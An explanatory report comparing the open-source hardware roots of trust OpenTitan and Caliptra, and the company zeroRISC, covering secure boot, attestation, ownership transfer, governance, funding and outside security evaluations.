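# OpenTitan, zeroRISC, Caliptra and other open-source roots of trust

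## What is OpenTitan, and who runs it?

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a silicon root of trust, the hardware that checks the first code a device runs and attests to the device's identity. Google started the project in 2018, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages it. The chipmaker Nuvoton manufactures the first commercial chip to use the design, and Google ships that chip in Chromebooks. zeroRISC, a company led by OpenTitan's founder Dominic Rizzo, sells products and services around the design. Caliptra is a separate root of trust for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started.

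A computer cannot rely on its software to verify itself, because tampered code can report the same result as genuine code. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to start with something certain and build a chain of trust from there. The root of trust is the start of that chain. The system trusts it without checking it, and each later piece of code must pass a check by the piece before it.

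### From power-on to a signed report

An OpenTitan chip on a server's motherboard can serve as what OpenTitan calls a Platform Integrity Module. The chip sits between the flash memory that holds the server's start-up firmware and the processors that will run it. Those processors stay in reset until the chip has measured the firmware. The chip itself has to start safely before it can measure anything.

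The first code an OpenTitan chip runs is stored in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. When the chip is switched on, the hardware allows only this code to execute. The ROM also contains public keys that belong to the "Silicon Creator", the organisation that set up the chip at the factory. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, a draft specification, the ROM code loads the next stage, called the ROM extension, and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It then checks the creator's signature against that digest. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the extension. If not, the chip tries a second stored copy, and if that fails too, it does not boot.

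The extension repeats the procedure on the next stage, the bootloader, but with the keys of the "Silicon Owner", whoever currently controls the device. This process, called secure boot, allows only start-up code with a valid signature to run. The draft describes RSA signatures. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that the production chip also supports SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

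A valid signature shows who approved a piece of code, but an organisation may have approved many versions, some with known bugs. Measured boot therefore records a fingerprint of each piece of code before it runs. OpenTitan puts the fingerprints of the ROM and its extension into a certificate. A hardware block called the key manager also creates a root key, which software never sees, by mixing secret values from the factory with facts about the device and the extension. A chip that runs a different extension therefore has a different root key.

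The last step is attestation, a signed report that proves the device's identity and what code it has started. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* specifies two identities. The Creator Identity key dates from manufacture and attests to the hardware and the first two boot stages. It signs a certificate for the Owner Identity key, which attests to the current owner and the bootloader's configuration and can sign keys for applications. A data-centre operator can follow these signatures back to the creator before letting the server join the network. The extension wipes the creator's private key from memory before any of the owner's code runs, so a compromised bootloader cannot use it to forge the report.

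The split between creator and owner also lets a device change owners. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner wipes any secrets and signs a command to unlock the device. The new owner supplies public keys, which the previous owner (or, less often, the creator) endorses with a signature. At the next boot, the ROM extension checks the endorsement, generates a fresh owner secret and stores the new keys. The old owner's keys stay on the chip until the new owner's code has booted successfully, in case the new keys are faulty. A buyer must trust the creator but not earlier owners, since no owner can alter the creator's boot stages. The creator cannot unlock a device that an owner has locked.

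### Open source code, partly closed chips

Engineers describe digital circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between small storage elements at each clock tick. They usually assemble a chip from IP blocks, which are reusable designs for parts such as an encryption engine. OpenTitan calls a complete design built from these blocks a "top level". Its first, Earl Grey, has 34 blocks by lowRISC's count, including Ibex, a small open-source processor.

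To turn RTL into a chip, software translates it into logic gates, engineers arrange the gates in a physical layout, and at tape-out they send the finished layout to the factory. The factory first makes a small batch of engineering samples for testing, and starts volume production only if those work. The result can be a separate chip on the circuit board (discrete) or a block inside a larger system on a chip (integrated). A system on a chip, or SoC, combines processors, memory and other functions on one piece of silicon.

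OpenTitan publishes the digital part of the chip, along with its tests, firmware and documentation. Other parts stay proprietary. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* includes among these the analogue circuits, the memories and power components supplied by the foundry (the chip factory), and the chip vendor's own software. The analogue parts matter for security. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* explains that one analogue block supplies the clocks, the regulated voltages, the raw random bits and the sensors that detect physical attacks, and that Nuvoton controls most of the block's countermeasures. In Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024), Rizzo called this approach a "very practical, non-ideological type of open source", in which the partners open what they feasibly can and buy in the rest.

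So the project's claim to transparency holds for the digital logic but not for the whole chip. Anyone can study how OpenTitan handles random bits, but not the circuit that produces them. Reading the RTL also cannot show that a particular chip matches it. Tests on finished chips help somewhat. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacks on both engineering samples and production chips. The researchers etched and milled the packages open, aimed lasers at the circuits to cause faults, and tried to extract keys through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its power use. They concluded that the security model is robust. But they worked with Google and lowRISC, and their public account lists methods and targets without individual findings, so it is better evidence that competent people attacked the chip than of how well the chip resisted.

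### From Google's own chip to Chromebooks

Google began shipping devices with off-the-shelf roots of trust in 2009. By 2014 it had decided it needed its own, because vendors gave it little or no access to their source code and their parts no longer fitted its needs in size, function or cost. It then developed Titan, a proprietary chip for its data centres and other products. OpenTitan applies the same idea to an open-source design, which the partners wrote from scratch.

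The partners began work on OpenTitan in 2018, about a year before announcing it. Google dates the start of the work to 2018, and *lowRISC*, a University of Cambridge profile by Drewry, Eckert and colleagues, gives the same year for the project's charter. Electronic Design dates Google's launch of OpenTitan to 2019, and lowRISC's *History* lists the start and the official launch as separate milestones. The project launched publicly on 5 November 2019, when Google's *OpenTitan* (2019) named ETH Zurich, G+D Mobile Security, Nuvoton and Western Digital as partners and lowRISC as the project's manager.

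Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) announced on 15 June 2023 that the code for Earl Grey, the first OpenTitan chip, was final and ready for layout and fabrication. lowRISC dates the tape-out to the same month. OpenTitan's own timeline lists "Earl Grey tapeout" under November 2023, but the text beneath that label describes the announcement of a different, integrated design. On 13 February 2024, lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) reported validated chips in hand and called this "commercial availability". That was an overstatement, because the chips were engineering samples. Nuvoton started fabricating the production version only around February 2025. Google announced the first Chromebooks with it on 4 March 2026, and at the time expected to have the chip in its data centres later that year. lowRISC notes that the existing OpenTitan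 chips are not open-market parts, so ordinary buyers still cannot get one.

Earl Grey, the design in those Chromebooks, is a discrete root of trust. It is a complete low-power microcontroller, hardened against physical attack. Darjeeling is the integrated counterpart, a secure subsystem for larger chips, and the chip company Rivos has used it in server processors. Peppermint, the newest design, is a small integrated root of trust for wearables and microcontrollers that stays in a low-power state except when there is security work to do. lowRISC announced it on 25 August in *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), as a joint effort with Sesame AI, a maker of voice agents and smart glasses. Peppermint's design is due in the second half of 2026 and its verification in the first half of 2027.

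A successor to Earl Grey is on a similar schedule. In *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), lowRISC promised faster hardware for the newer post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA and ML-KEM, and optional support for CHERI, which attaches limits to every memory pointer so that buggy software cannot use a pointer to access memory outside them. The original Earl Grey lacks full post-quantum support partly because some of those algorithms became standards only in August 2024, more than a year after its tape-out.

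### Who decides

lowRISC is OpenTitan's steward. It maintains the legal framework, runs the committees and the test infrastructure, and employs engineers who work on the code. Strategy belongs to a Governing Board with one seat for each top-tier member. OpenTitan lists four people on it, from Google, Nuvoton, the security company Giesecke+Devrient and lowRISC. A vote needs at least 60% of members to take part and 75% of those voting to agree. On a board of four, this means three votes in favour, so no single organisation can force a decision through, or block one that the other three want.

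Below the Board, a Technical Committee rules on formal proposals to change the design and appoints the committers, the people who can merge code. Each top-tier and middle-tier member gets one seat, and the Board can appoint others. OpenTitan currently lists five people on the committee, from lowRISC, Google and Nuvoton, and an empty seat for Giesecke+Devrient.

The Board is a narrower group than the coalition that produced the first chip. In February 2024 lowRISC counted nine members in that coalition, including Western Digital, Seagate, Rivos and zeroRISC, and only three of the nine now have seats on the Board. OpenTitan previously had a Steering Committee and a Project Director, Rizzo, according to its code repository. Google has more influence than its one vote in four gives it, because it is the first big user of the chip, provides lowRISC with long-term funding, and joined lowRISC's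 own board before OpenTitan began.

### What is free, and what members pay for

OpenTitan publishes its hardware designs, software and tools for free under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. Any company, member or not, may modify the design, manufacture it and sell the result without publishing its changes.

Members get influence and know-how. The project began with a few partners who contributed both money and engineers. On 23 January 2026, lowRISC added cheaper silver and bronze tiers below the gold one and offered the private documents from the first chips as membership benefits (*Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable*, 2026). Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it.

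| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| Anyone, free | RTL, tests, firmware, tools and public documentation; a public dashboard of test results |
| Bronze members | Full test and coverage reports; training for contributors; places in working groups |
| Silver members | Integration guides and checklists; settings for design tools; documents for security certification; a Technical Committee seat |
| Gold members | A Governing Board seat; use of the OpenTitan trademark; early notice of security flaws; the tape-out checklist |

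There are also tiers for makers of chip-design software, who provide their tools to the project, and for universities and non-profits, who pay little or nothing.

Early notice of vulnerabilities is probably the most important item in the table. Gold members who sign an additional confidentiality agreement learn of a vulnerability before the fix is in place. Building a chip from the free code doesn't give a company this right, and neither does bronze or silver membership. The certification documents also matter, because certification takes considerable effort and requires specialist laboratories. lowRISC strongly recommends membership to anyone who designs a chip around OpenTitan. It has an interest in recruiting members, but a product does need the closed parts and certification work as well as the free code.

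lowRISC gives several reasons for running an open project this way. One is "IP pollution", the risk that someone contributes material to which another company holds the rights. Contributors therefore sign licence agreements, and most of the code comes from members and academics. lowRISC also wants a board of partners with a stake in the result, and steady money for servers, test systems and tools.

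OpenTitan's permissive licence rules out the royalties that chip-design firms usually rely on, so lowRISC needs other income. It lists its sources as long-term support from philanthropists and strategic partners such as Google, government grants, membership fees, engineering contracts and technical support. lowRISC is a community interest company with no shareholders. It cannot pay dividends or be acquired by another company, and it puts any surplus back into its mission.

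Membership fees pay first for legal compliance, vulnerability handling and infrastructure, and then for community work, quality and publicity. New features come last, and OpenTitan acknowledges that the earlier items have so far used up the budget. New designs such as Peppermint therefore depend on grants or on partners who contribute engineers or money.

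## What does zeroRISC add to OpenTitan?

zeroRISC sells an operating system and a cloud service for controlling devices that contain an OpenTitan root of trust. Its engineers also contribute to the open design itself. Some press reports describe a zeroRISC chip, but the company depends on partners to manufacture and supply one.

### How the company began

In slides for the standards body GlobalPlatform, Rizzo (2026) traces the idea behind OpenTitan to about 2014 and Honest Machines, a proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA for hardware that users could verify. Rizzo describes OpenTitan as essentially the same idea with a business motive, which was to keep buying off-the-shelf equipment while holding it to a consistent security standard.

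In January 2023, as the first tape-out approached, Google made staffing decisions that affected Rizzo and several colleagues. Rizzo told VentureBeat that they saw this as an opportunity. They raised money in Cambridge, England, the week Silicon Valley Bank ran into trouble, and founded Boston-based zeroRISC that April. The company had 14 people when it launched publicly in October.

zeroRISC names only one founder, Rizzo. lowRISC (2023) credited the company's founding to "top contributors and original project founders from Google", and SecurityWeek credited it to members of the original team, "including" Rizzo. Both descriptions imply more than one founder, but neither source identified a second, so there is no good basis for calling any particular colleague a co-founder.

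At the October launch, zeroRISC announced $5 million in seed funding, led by Cambridge Angels, a British network of private investors. In June 2025 it announced another $10 million, led by the investment firm Fontinalis Partners. Ray Stata, a co-founder of the chipmaker Analog Devices, and Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, also invested. The following month zeroRISC (2025) appointed two directors: Zakir Durumeric, a Stanford professor who founded the internet-security company Censys, and David Gammon, an investor who also sits on the board of Raspberry Pi. The $15 million total is modest for developing chips, but it pays for more work in software and services.

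### Rizzo's two jobs

For at least two months in 2023, Rizzo seems to have led both zeroRISC and OpenTitan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dominic Rizzo*, he led OpenTitan through its first tape-out, which lowRISC dates to June, two months after he founded zeroRISC. According to an undated OpenTitan governance text, he also represented lowRISC's board on the Steering Committee as Project Director. This was awkward because he was acting for the project's neutral host while building a business on the project.

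The post of director has since disappeared. OpenTitan's *Project Governance* puts no single person above the Governing Board and the Technical Committee.

It is less clear whether zeroRISC is still a member. lowRISC lists it among "partners & contributors" on a page that lowRISC has probably updated since March 2026, because it mentions OpenTitan chips in production Chromebooks. But a contributor need not be a paying member. zeroRISC called itself a member of the project in 2023 and 2024, a "leading project contributor" in June 2025, and just a "leading open-source contributor" by March 2026. Gold and silver members have seats on the Technical Committee, and nobody from zeroRISC sits on it, so if the company is still a member, it is probably a bronze one.

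### The Integrity Management Platform

zeroRISC divides its product, the Integrity Management Platform, into silicon, software and services. The silicon is an OpenTitan-based root of trust, either a discrete chip or a block inside a customer's SoC. It holds the device's keys and carries out secure boot and attestation.

The software is a small operating system that runs on the root of trust. zeroRISC builds it on Tock, an open-source operating system written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors before a program can run. An ordinary computer gives each program its own set of memory addresses. OpenTitan lacks the hardware for this, so its programs share one set of addresses and the operating system must keep them out of each other's memory in another way. Kat Fox of zeroRISC explains how Tock does this. Before a program runs, Tock sets in the processor which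 parts of memory the program may read, write or execute, and the processor raises a fault if the program touches anything else. Inside Tock's core, the Rust compiler prevents one component from accessing another's data.

Tock also extends the chain of signature checks by checking each application after the chip's boot code has checked the owner's bootloader. A device owner can therefore let an outside firm sign applications and later withdraw that permission.

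The cloud service manages many such devices at once. VentureBeat says it covers everything from initial configuration and the creation of each chip's identity to ownership transfer and updates in the field. SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025) adds real-time attestation and security policy management. zeroRISC's claim that customers can separate a device's security from the place where it was made is only partly true, because the factory gives the chip its first identity and the buyer still has to trust whoever ran that step.

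### One device, from factory to final owner

Suppose a company makes controllers for water pumps and sells them to a water utility. zeroRISC describes its cloud service only in outline, so the chip-level steps below come from OpenTitan's specifications.

Provisioning starts at the factory, where the chip maker gives each chip a Creator Identity, a certificate for that identity, and the secrets that the chip's defences need. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* allows this step only during manufacturing. zeroRISC's service begins with this step.

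The controller company then becomes the chip's first owner, either at the chip factory or through a later transfer. It sets up an Owner Identity, signs the bootloader, and installs the operating system and its own pump-monitoring application. Before shipping a controller, it can request an attestation report and reject the unit if the report fails verification.

When the utility buys the controllers, the seller unlocks each chip and endorses the utility's keys. After the transfer, the utility decides which bootloader may run. It can still let the controller company sign updates to the pump application.

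Without a service like zeroRISC's, the controller company would have to run its own signing system, keep a record of every chip and work out a handover procedure with each buyer. The service can take over that work, but the controller company must still consent to the handover. If the controller company went bankrupt before unlocking the chips, the chip maker could not unlock them for the utility.

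### What is open and what is for sale

Broadly, zeroRISC gives away circuit designs and charges for related products and services. At its launch, it promised to develop discrete and integrated roots of trust as open source, but planned to make its cloud services proprietary, along with a kit for building the integrated version into a customer's chip. It did not specify a licence for its operating system. The Tock operating system is open source, and zeroRISC has been working with Tock's developers to merge one of zeroRISC's improvements, which lets Tock load an application wherever there is free memory.

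In March 2026 zeroRISC also published Cryptolib, its cryptographic library, together with the hardware that runs it. The hardware includes a coprocessor for conventional and post-quantum algorithms, which zeroRISC developed with the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Taiwan's Academia Sinica. OpenTitan is extending its own coprocessor for the same post-quantum algorithms, so the two organisations may end up maintaining separate hardware for them.

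### zeroRISC's work on the shared design

The contribution that zeroRISC publicises most is secure boot with SLH-DSA, the post-quantum signature scheme formerly called SPHINCS+. Much of this work is older than the company. Jade Philipoom, a zeroRISC engineer, says that Peter Schwabe, one of the scheme's inventors, suggested it when they met at a conference in 2022. With Schwabe's help, Philipoom had it checking a signature in simulation the next day. The Technical Committee had approved the plan by early January 2023, and the code for the scheme was complete in late February, but zeroRISC did not exist until April. The credit therefore belongs to OpenTitan's contributors, some of whom now work at zeroRISC.

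They chose SLH-DSA, a conservative scheme, because the ROM is permanent. If an attacker learned to forge the signatures that the ROM accepts, every chip in the field would stay vulnerable. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, the well-studied algorithms that produce digital fingerprints, while ML-DSA relies on newer mathematics.

Two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, can produce much smaller signatures, but they are stateful. The signer has a stock of one-time keys and must keep a record of which ones it has used. Using a key twice breaks the security, and restoring an old backup can cause this. SLH-DSA is stateless, so the signer needs no such record. OpenTitan's FAQ mistakenly calls it stateful, but SLH stands for "stateless hash-based".

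SPHINCS+ signatures are large, at about 8 kilobytes each, and slow to check. Earl Grey takes about 9.3 milliseconds to check one with the updated version of the code, compared with 2.4 for the commonly used RSA signatures and 4.2 for the elliptic-curve alternative. The chip's manufacturer can therefore leave SPHINCS+ switched off. If it is on, the chip also requires a conventional signature, in case the new code contains a bug. The first chips implement a version of SPHINCS+ that predates the final standard and is incompatible with it. The contributors updated the code in 2024 for the next tape-out.

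Philipoom and Stefan Kölbl, another of the scheme's inventors, also looked for settings better suited to firmware. The standard version allows so many signatures per key that nobody needs to count them. Philipoom and Kölbl lowered the limit to about a million, enough for a company to sign once a month for 87,000 years. This made signatures 58% smaller and cut the time OpenTitan takes to check them by 79%. The US standards agency NIST said in 2024 that it planned to standardise settings with lower limits.

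Other contributions are less visible. Sekhar and Fox, in *Tidying Up*, describe work with Rivos on erasing secrets from chips that go out of service. OpenTitan keeps some secrets in fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore, and a power cut during erasure could leave part of a secret readable. The new design marks a section as erased before erasing it, so the chip blocks access to that section even if the erasure is interrupted. zeroRISC also helped develop OpenTitan's first integrated design, which it announced jointly with lowRISC in *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (lowRISC, 2023).

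### What a customer can buy

In February 2024 zeroRISC offered the Earl Grey chip through an early-access programme with Nuvoton and Winbond, the memory maker in Nuvoton's parent group. That May, Electronic Design reported that zeroRISC did not sell the chip itself and that its partners would supply it. More than a year later, the programme was still a way for companies to "express interest in the first silicon or future collaboration". What buyers could get therefore did not match the "first discrete open market chip" that zeroRISC advertised at its launch, or SiliconANGLE's June 2025 description of a chip as the company's "core offering".

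None of the companies has published its terms, but Nuvoton probably makes the chip mainly for Google and considers other customers case by case, with zeroRISC making some of the introductions. That would make the programme compatible with lowRISC's statement that the existing chips are not open-market parts.

An outside company can apply for early access or build the free design into its own silicon. It can also experiment with the design in a simulator or on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. zeroRISC and Winbond planned to have an integrated version in production during 2024, but zeroRISC did not mention such a release in its June 2025 funding announcement or its March 2026 cryptography announcement.

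Those announcements name investors, chipmakers and research partners, but no customer that uses the platform. zeroRISC may have customers that prefer to stay anonymous, but there is little public evidence of demand, even though the company has been selling since 2023.

### Where zeroRISC and lowRISC overlap

A company that wants an OpenTitan block in its own chip can get help from either lowRISC or zeroRISC. lowRISC's engineering services include support for certification under FIPS (the US government's standards for cryptography) and Common Criteria (an international scheme for evaluating security products).

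| What the customer needs | lowRISC | zeroRISC |
|---|---|---|
| Help fitting the block into a larger chip | Paid engineering; private guides for silver and gold members | Proprietary integration kit |
| Security certification | Paid support; private documents for silver and gold members | Contributions to the open design, such as erasure that meets FIPS rules |
| New cryptographic algorithms | Paid engineering | Open-source Cryptolib and coprocessor |
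| An operating system for the root of trust | Not among its listed services | Rust-based system built on Tock |
| Managing devices after they ship | Not among its listed services | Proprietary cloud service |

lowRISC and zeroRISC compete most directly over integration. lowRISC is also developing Peppermint for wearables and other small connected devices, and zeroRISC has pursued connected devices since its launch.

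zeroRISC needs lowRISC more than lowRISC needs zeroRISC. zeroRISC's products depend on a design that lowRISC maintains. Under OpenTitan's membership terms, zeroRISC may also learn of a flaw in that design later than gold members such as Google and Nuvoton do.

But lowRISC does gain from companies like zeroRISC. Erez Naory, a Nuvoton vice president, argued at zeroRISC's launch that software and services would be the key to OpenTitan's adoption. Device management is one such service, and lowRISC does not offer it. lowRISC introduced the bronze tier partly for companies that sell software or services for OpenTitan hardware.

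### Standards and policy

Rizzo also chairs the Trusted Open Source Silicon Task Force at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices. The task force tries to align open designs with industry security standards, and GlobalPlatform profiles the company in *zeroRISC Inc*. In his slides for GlobalPlatform, Rizzo appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. He argues that buyers can check a vendor's claims about an open chip but have to take them on trust for a closed one. This doesn't apply to OpenTitan's analogue parts, which are closed.

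Rizzo is Senior Fellow for Secure Hardware and Supply Chain Trust at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The work covers export controls, certification, legal liability and the use of attestation to verify advanced computing hardware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Dominic Rizzo* gives the same biography. Rizzo has a commercial interest in these questions, since a legal requirement for hardware attestation would probably increase demand for what zeroRISC sells.

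## How does Caliptra's job differ from OpenTitan's?

Caliptra is a block inside a data-centre chip. It gives that chip an identity and reports which code the chip has started. OpenTitan's first design, Earl Grey, is a separate chip that can check the firmware of a whole server or laptop. The two can work side by side, but newer versions of both projects compete for the same place inside the processor.

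### Why four companies wanted one small block

Microsoft, Google and AMD announced Caliptra in 2022 at an event of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group where data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that NVIDIA joined slightly later, but OCP's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* credits all four companies with defining Caliptra. On 13 December 2022 the project joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation body for open-source hardware. According to CHIPS Alliance (2022), the alliance would oversee the RTL, firmware and tests, while OCP kept the specification.

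A server contains many chips that run their own firmware, including processors, graphics chips, network cards and drives. Google and Microsoft each wanted a different kind of root of trust inside these chips. As SemiAnalysis understood it, AMD had requests from both and brought the two companies together around a common design.

Caliptra's founders cared more about uniformity than features. AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna called it "a story of consistency" rather than differentiation. Bryan Kelly, a hardware security architect at Microsoft, warned that good security technology weakens as managers add to it. Chip makers are supposed to adopt Caliptra's reference code without changing it. The first design was also small, well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre process, according to an engineer who worked on it.

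Caliptra's founders kept it small by giving it only part of the usual work of a root of trust. NIST SP 800-193, a US standard for resilient firmware, calls for protection (accepting only authorised updates), detection (noticing corrupted code) and recovery (restoring good code). Caliptra began with measurement and identity, which support detection, and left updates and recovery to other hardware.

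CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, gives a security reason for this. A discrete root of trust reads firmware over wires on the circuit board, where a reasonably skilled attacker can insert a device that feeds it false data. Tampering with signals inside a processor is much harder, so detection is more secure there. Updates and recovery benefit less from the move, because an attacker with physical access can block them in either place.

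### From a secret in fuses to a signed report

Caliptra's identity begins with a random seed that the chip maker stores in fuses in scrambled form. Each time the chip starts from cold, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed without exposing it to software, derives the device's first key from it and clears the unscrambled copy.

Caliptra then builds a series of keys using DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard that derives each new secret from the previous one plus facts about the device and its code:

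1. The first key identifies the hardware. The chip maker signs a certificate for it at the factory, and nobody can renew it later.
2. The second key also depends on random values that the owner can add after delivery. If someone stole the factory secret before the chip arrived, they could not derive this key. There are only two 16-byte slots for such values, and each works once, so a second-hand buyer may find them used.
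3. The third key depends on the first part of Caliptra's firmware, the owner's public key and whether debugging is on. That firmware derives a fourth key in the same way from the main firmware.

Each key signs the certificate for the next. As in OpenTitan, changed firmware leads to a different key.

Caliptra accepts only firmware that both the chip maker and the owner have signed. In its basic form, it reads the owner's public key from the firmware at each cold start and keeps it until the next one. OpenTitan stores the owner's keys permanently and requires a formal transfer to replace them. Caliptra's approach makes resale simpler, but a remote verifier has to check the chip's attestation report to see whose key it accepted. A chip maker can also restrict Caliptra to one owner by storing a hash of that owner's key in fuses.

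Caliptra also has to report on firmware that runs elsewhere on the chip. In the specification's passive mode, the processor's own ROM starts at the same time as Caliptra's. The processor's code takes a fingerprint of each new piece of firmware and stores it in Caliptra before running that firmware. Caliptra can then sign the collected fingerprints and report them to whoever is checking the device, a process called attestation. Until Caliptra's main firmware is running, its ROM can hold only eight fingerprints. If the processor sends more before then, attestation must stay off until the next cold start.

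In passive mode, Caliptra depends on the processor to send accurate fingerprints. CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but lists no mitigation. A buyer therefore has to trust the processor maker's ROM as well as Caliptra.

### What version 2 added

Caliptra 1.0 covered identity, measurement and attestation. A project slide deck, also titled CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025.

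Version 2.0 introduced the Caliptra Subsystem, which adds the parts needed for a full root of trust to the original Core. These include controllers for the fuses and the chip's life cycle, and a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chip maker's firmware. Caliptra checks this firmware before the MCU can run it. The MCU then fetches the chip's remaining firmware, and Caliptra authorises each piece. In passive mode, Caliptra only records what the processor loads, whereas in the Subsystem it also decides what may run.

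The Subsystem can also receive its firmware from elsewhere in the server, typically from the small management processor on the motherboard. OCP calls this streaming boot. It helps a device with corrupted firmware recover by supplying a good copy.

Version 2.1 followed in October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ownership transfer among the release's capabilities, along with hardware for the post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA, which signs data, and ML-KEM, which establishes shared keys. The release also added L.O.C.K., a system that Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to manage the keys of self-encrypting drives.

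Caliptra has grown a lot since Kelly spoke of keeping it lean. *Caliptra 2.1*, by Microsoft's Bryankel (2025), puts the complete Subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. The founders kept part of the original idea. Chip makers put their own features in the MCU's firmware, outside the Core, and can still use the Core alone.

### How the designs compare

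| | Earl Grey (OpenTitan) | Darjeeling (OpenTitan) | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Separate chip | Inside a larger chip | Inside a larger chip |
| Main use | Root of trust for a whole device | Root of trust for a processor, a chiplet or a whole platform | Root of trust for a data-centre chip |
| Main processor | Ibex | Ibex | VeeR EL2 |
| Post-quantum support | SLH-DSA for secure boot | SLH-DSA for secure boot | ML-DSA and ML-KEM hardware |

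VeeR EL2, like Ibex, is open source and uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. The bigger difference is in protection against physical attack. Darjeeling runs a second copy of Ibex in lockstep with the first, so it can catch a fault that affects only one of them. Ibex can also insert dummy instructions, which makes its power use harder to interpret.

OpenTitan's firmware takes similar precautions. It represents "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two values differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips a single bit cannot turn one into the other.

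Caliptra's specification excludes attacks that open the chip's package. It covers voltage glitches, power measurements and other attacks from outside the package, but its countermeasures are a "strong recommendation", and it leaves the analogue circuits and physical layout to the chip maker. Two chips with identical Caliptra code may therefore differ in how well they resist attack. These limits make sense because a thief can take a Chromebook with an OpenTitan chip home and work on it for months, but few attackers can do that with a data-centre processor containing Caliptra.

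Caliptra has a dedicated circuit, Adams Bridge, for the post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA and ML-KEM. OpenTitan has OTBN (OpenTitan Big Number accelerator), a programmable coprocessor designed for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Developers can add an algorithm to OTBN by writing a new program, without changing the chip, so it is easier to adapt to other algorithms. But OTBN will lack hardware tailored to ML-DSA and ML-KEM until Earl Grey 2, so Caliptra is ahead on those two for now.

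### What outside testers found

In August and September 2023, Microsoft paid the security firm NCC Group to review version 0.9 of Caliptra. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the ROM and both stages of firmware. The reviewers looked for ways to bypass firmware checks, drop measurements or leak secrets, and found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers addressed before publication. The review was part of an OCP auditing programme that NCC Group had helped to create.

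OpenTitan's best-known outside tests were on finished chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports the laser and side-channel attacks described earlier, along with several hardening measures that resulted from the work. The institute has since joined OpenTitan as a testing partner, which gives it earlier access to designs but makes it less of an outsider. Each chip maker that uses Caliptra does its own physical design, so a similar test of Caliptra would apply mainly to one company's chip.

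*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using AI agents to search both projects for bugs. The agents received a summary of what each design must protect against, proposed bugs, challenged one another's findings and tried to reproduce the surviving ones in the project's own test system. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, of which 46 were in Caliptra, eight in OpenTitan and ten in OpenPRoT, a separate firmware project.

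These totals do not show that OpenTitan is safer. Caliptra's main firmware accounts for 37 of the findings, but the researchers scanned it repeatedly with three AI models and may have counted some bugs more than once. They scanned each OpenTitan target only once. The system also misses many bugs. In a separate test, it found ten of 34 known Caliptra bugs with one model and 17 with another.

Five of the OpenTitan bugs were in Earl Grey's hardware code, which nobody can patch once the chip is made. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details while maintainers worked on fixes, so it is unclear whether these bugs affect the chips already in Chromebooks.

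### What has shipped

OpenTitan is used in Chromebooks. Caliptra is probably more widely adopted, but its use is harder to trace to particular products. In April 2024, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* reported that the first chips with Caliptra would reach the market in 2026. By November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues described Caliptra as shipping in production but did not name a chip.

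In 2025, Bryankel claimed "broad adoption" of Caliptra, and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers increasingly embed it. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, says its TCU chip design contains Caliptra, but that doesn't establish how many servers use it.

### Who decides, and who pays

Caliptra's four founding companies form its technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Three of the four must therefore agree, as on OpenTitan's current four-member board. The committee also controls governance and the Caliptra trademark.

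The projects differ in how a newcomer gains influence. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra for free after signing a licence agreement, and anyone can attend its meetings, but only the founders vote. At OpenTitan, a company can get a vote by paying for membership.

Both projects use the Apache 2.0 licence, so Caliptra's founders cannot stop a company from modifying the code, but they can refuse to let it use the trademark. They may have more influence as customers. After speaking to engineers in 2022, SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require Caliptra in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. That would leave chip makers that want their business little choice but to include it.

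### One server with both

Consider a hypothetical server with an Earl Grey chip on its motherboard and Caliptra in passive mode inside its main processor. Google already does something like the first half with its own Titan chip, which Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes as the root of trust for its servers and network equipment. The start-up could go as follows:

1. Earl Grey checks its own code. It holds the processor in reset while it measures the firmware in the motherboard's flash memory.
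2. Earl Grey releases the processor. Caliptra derives its keys and checks its own firmware.
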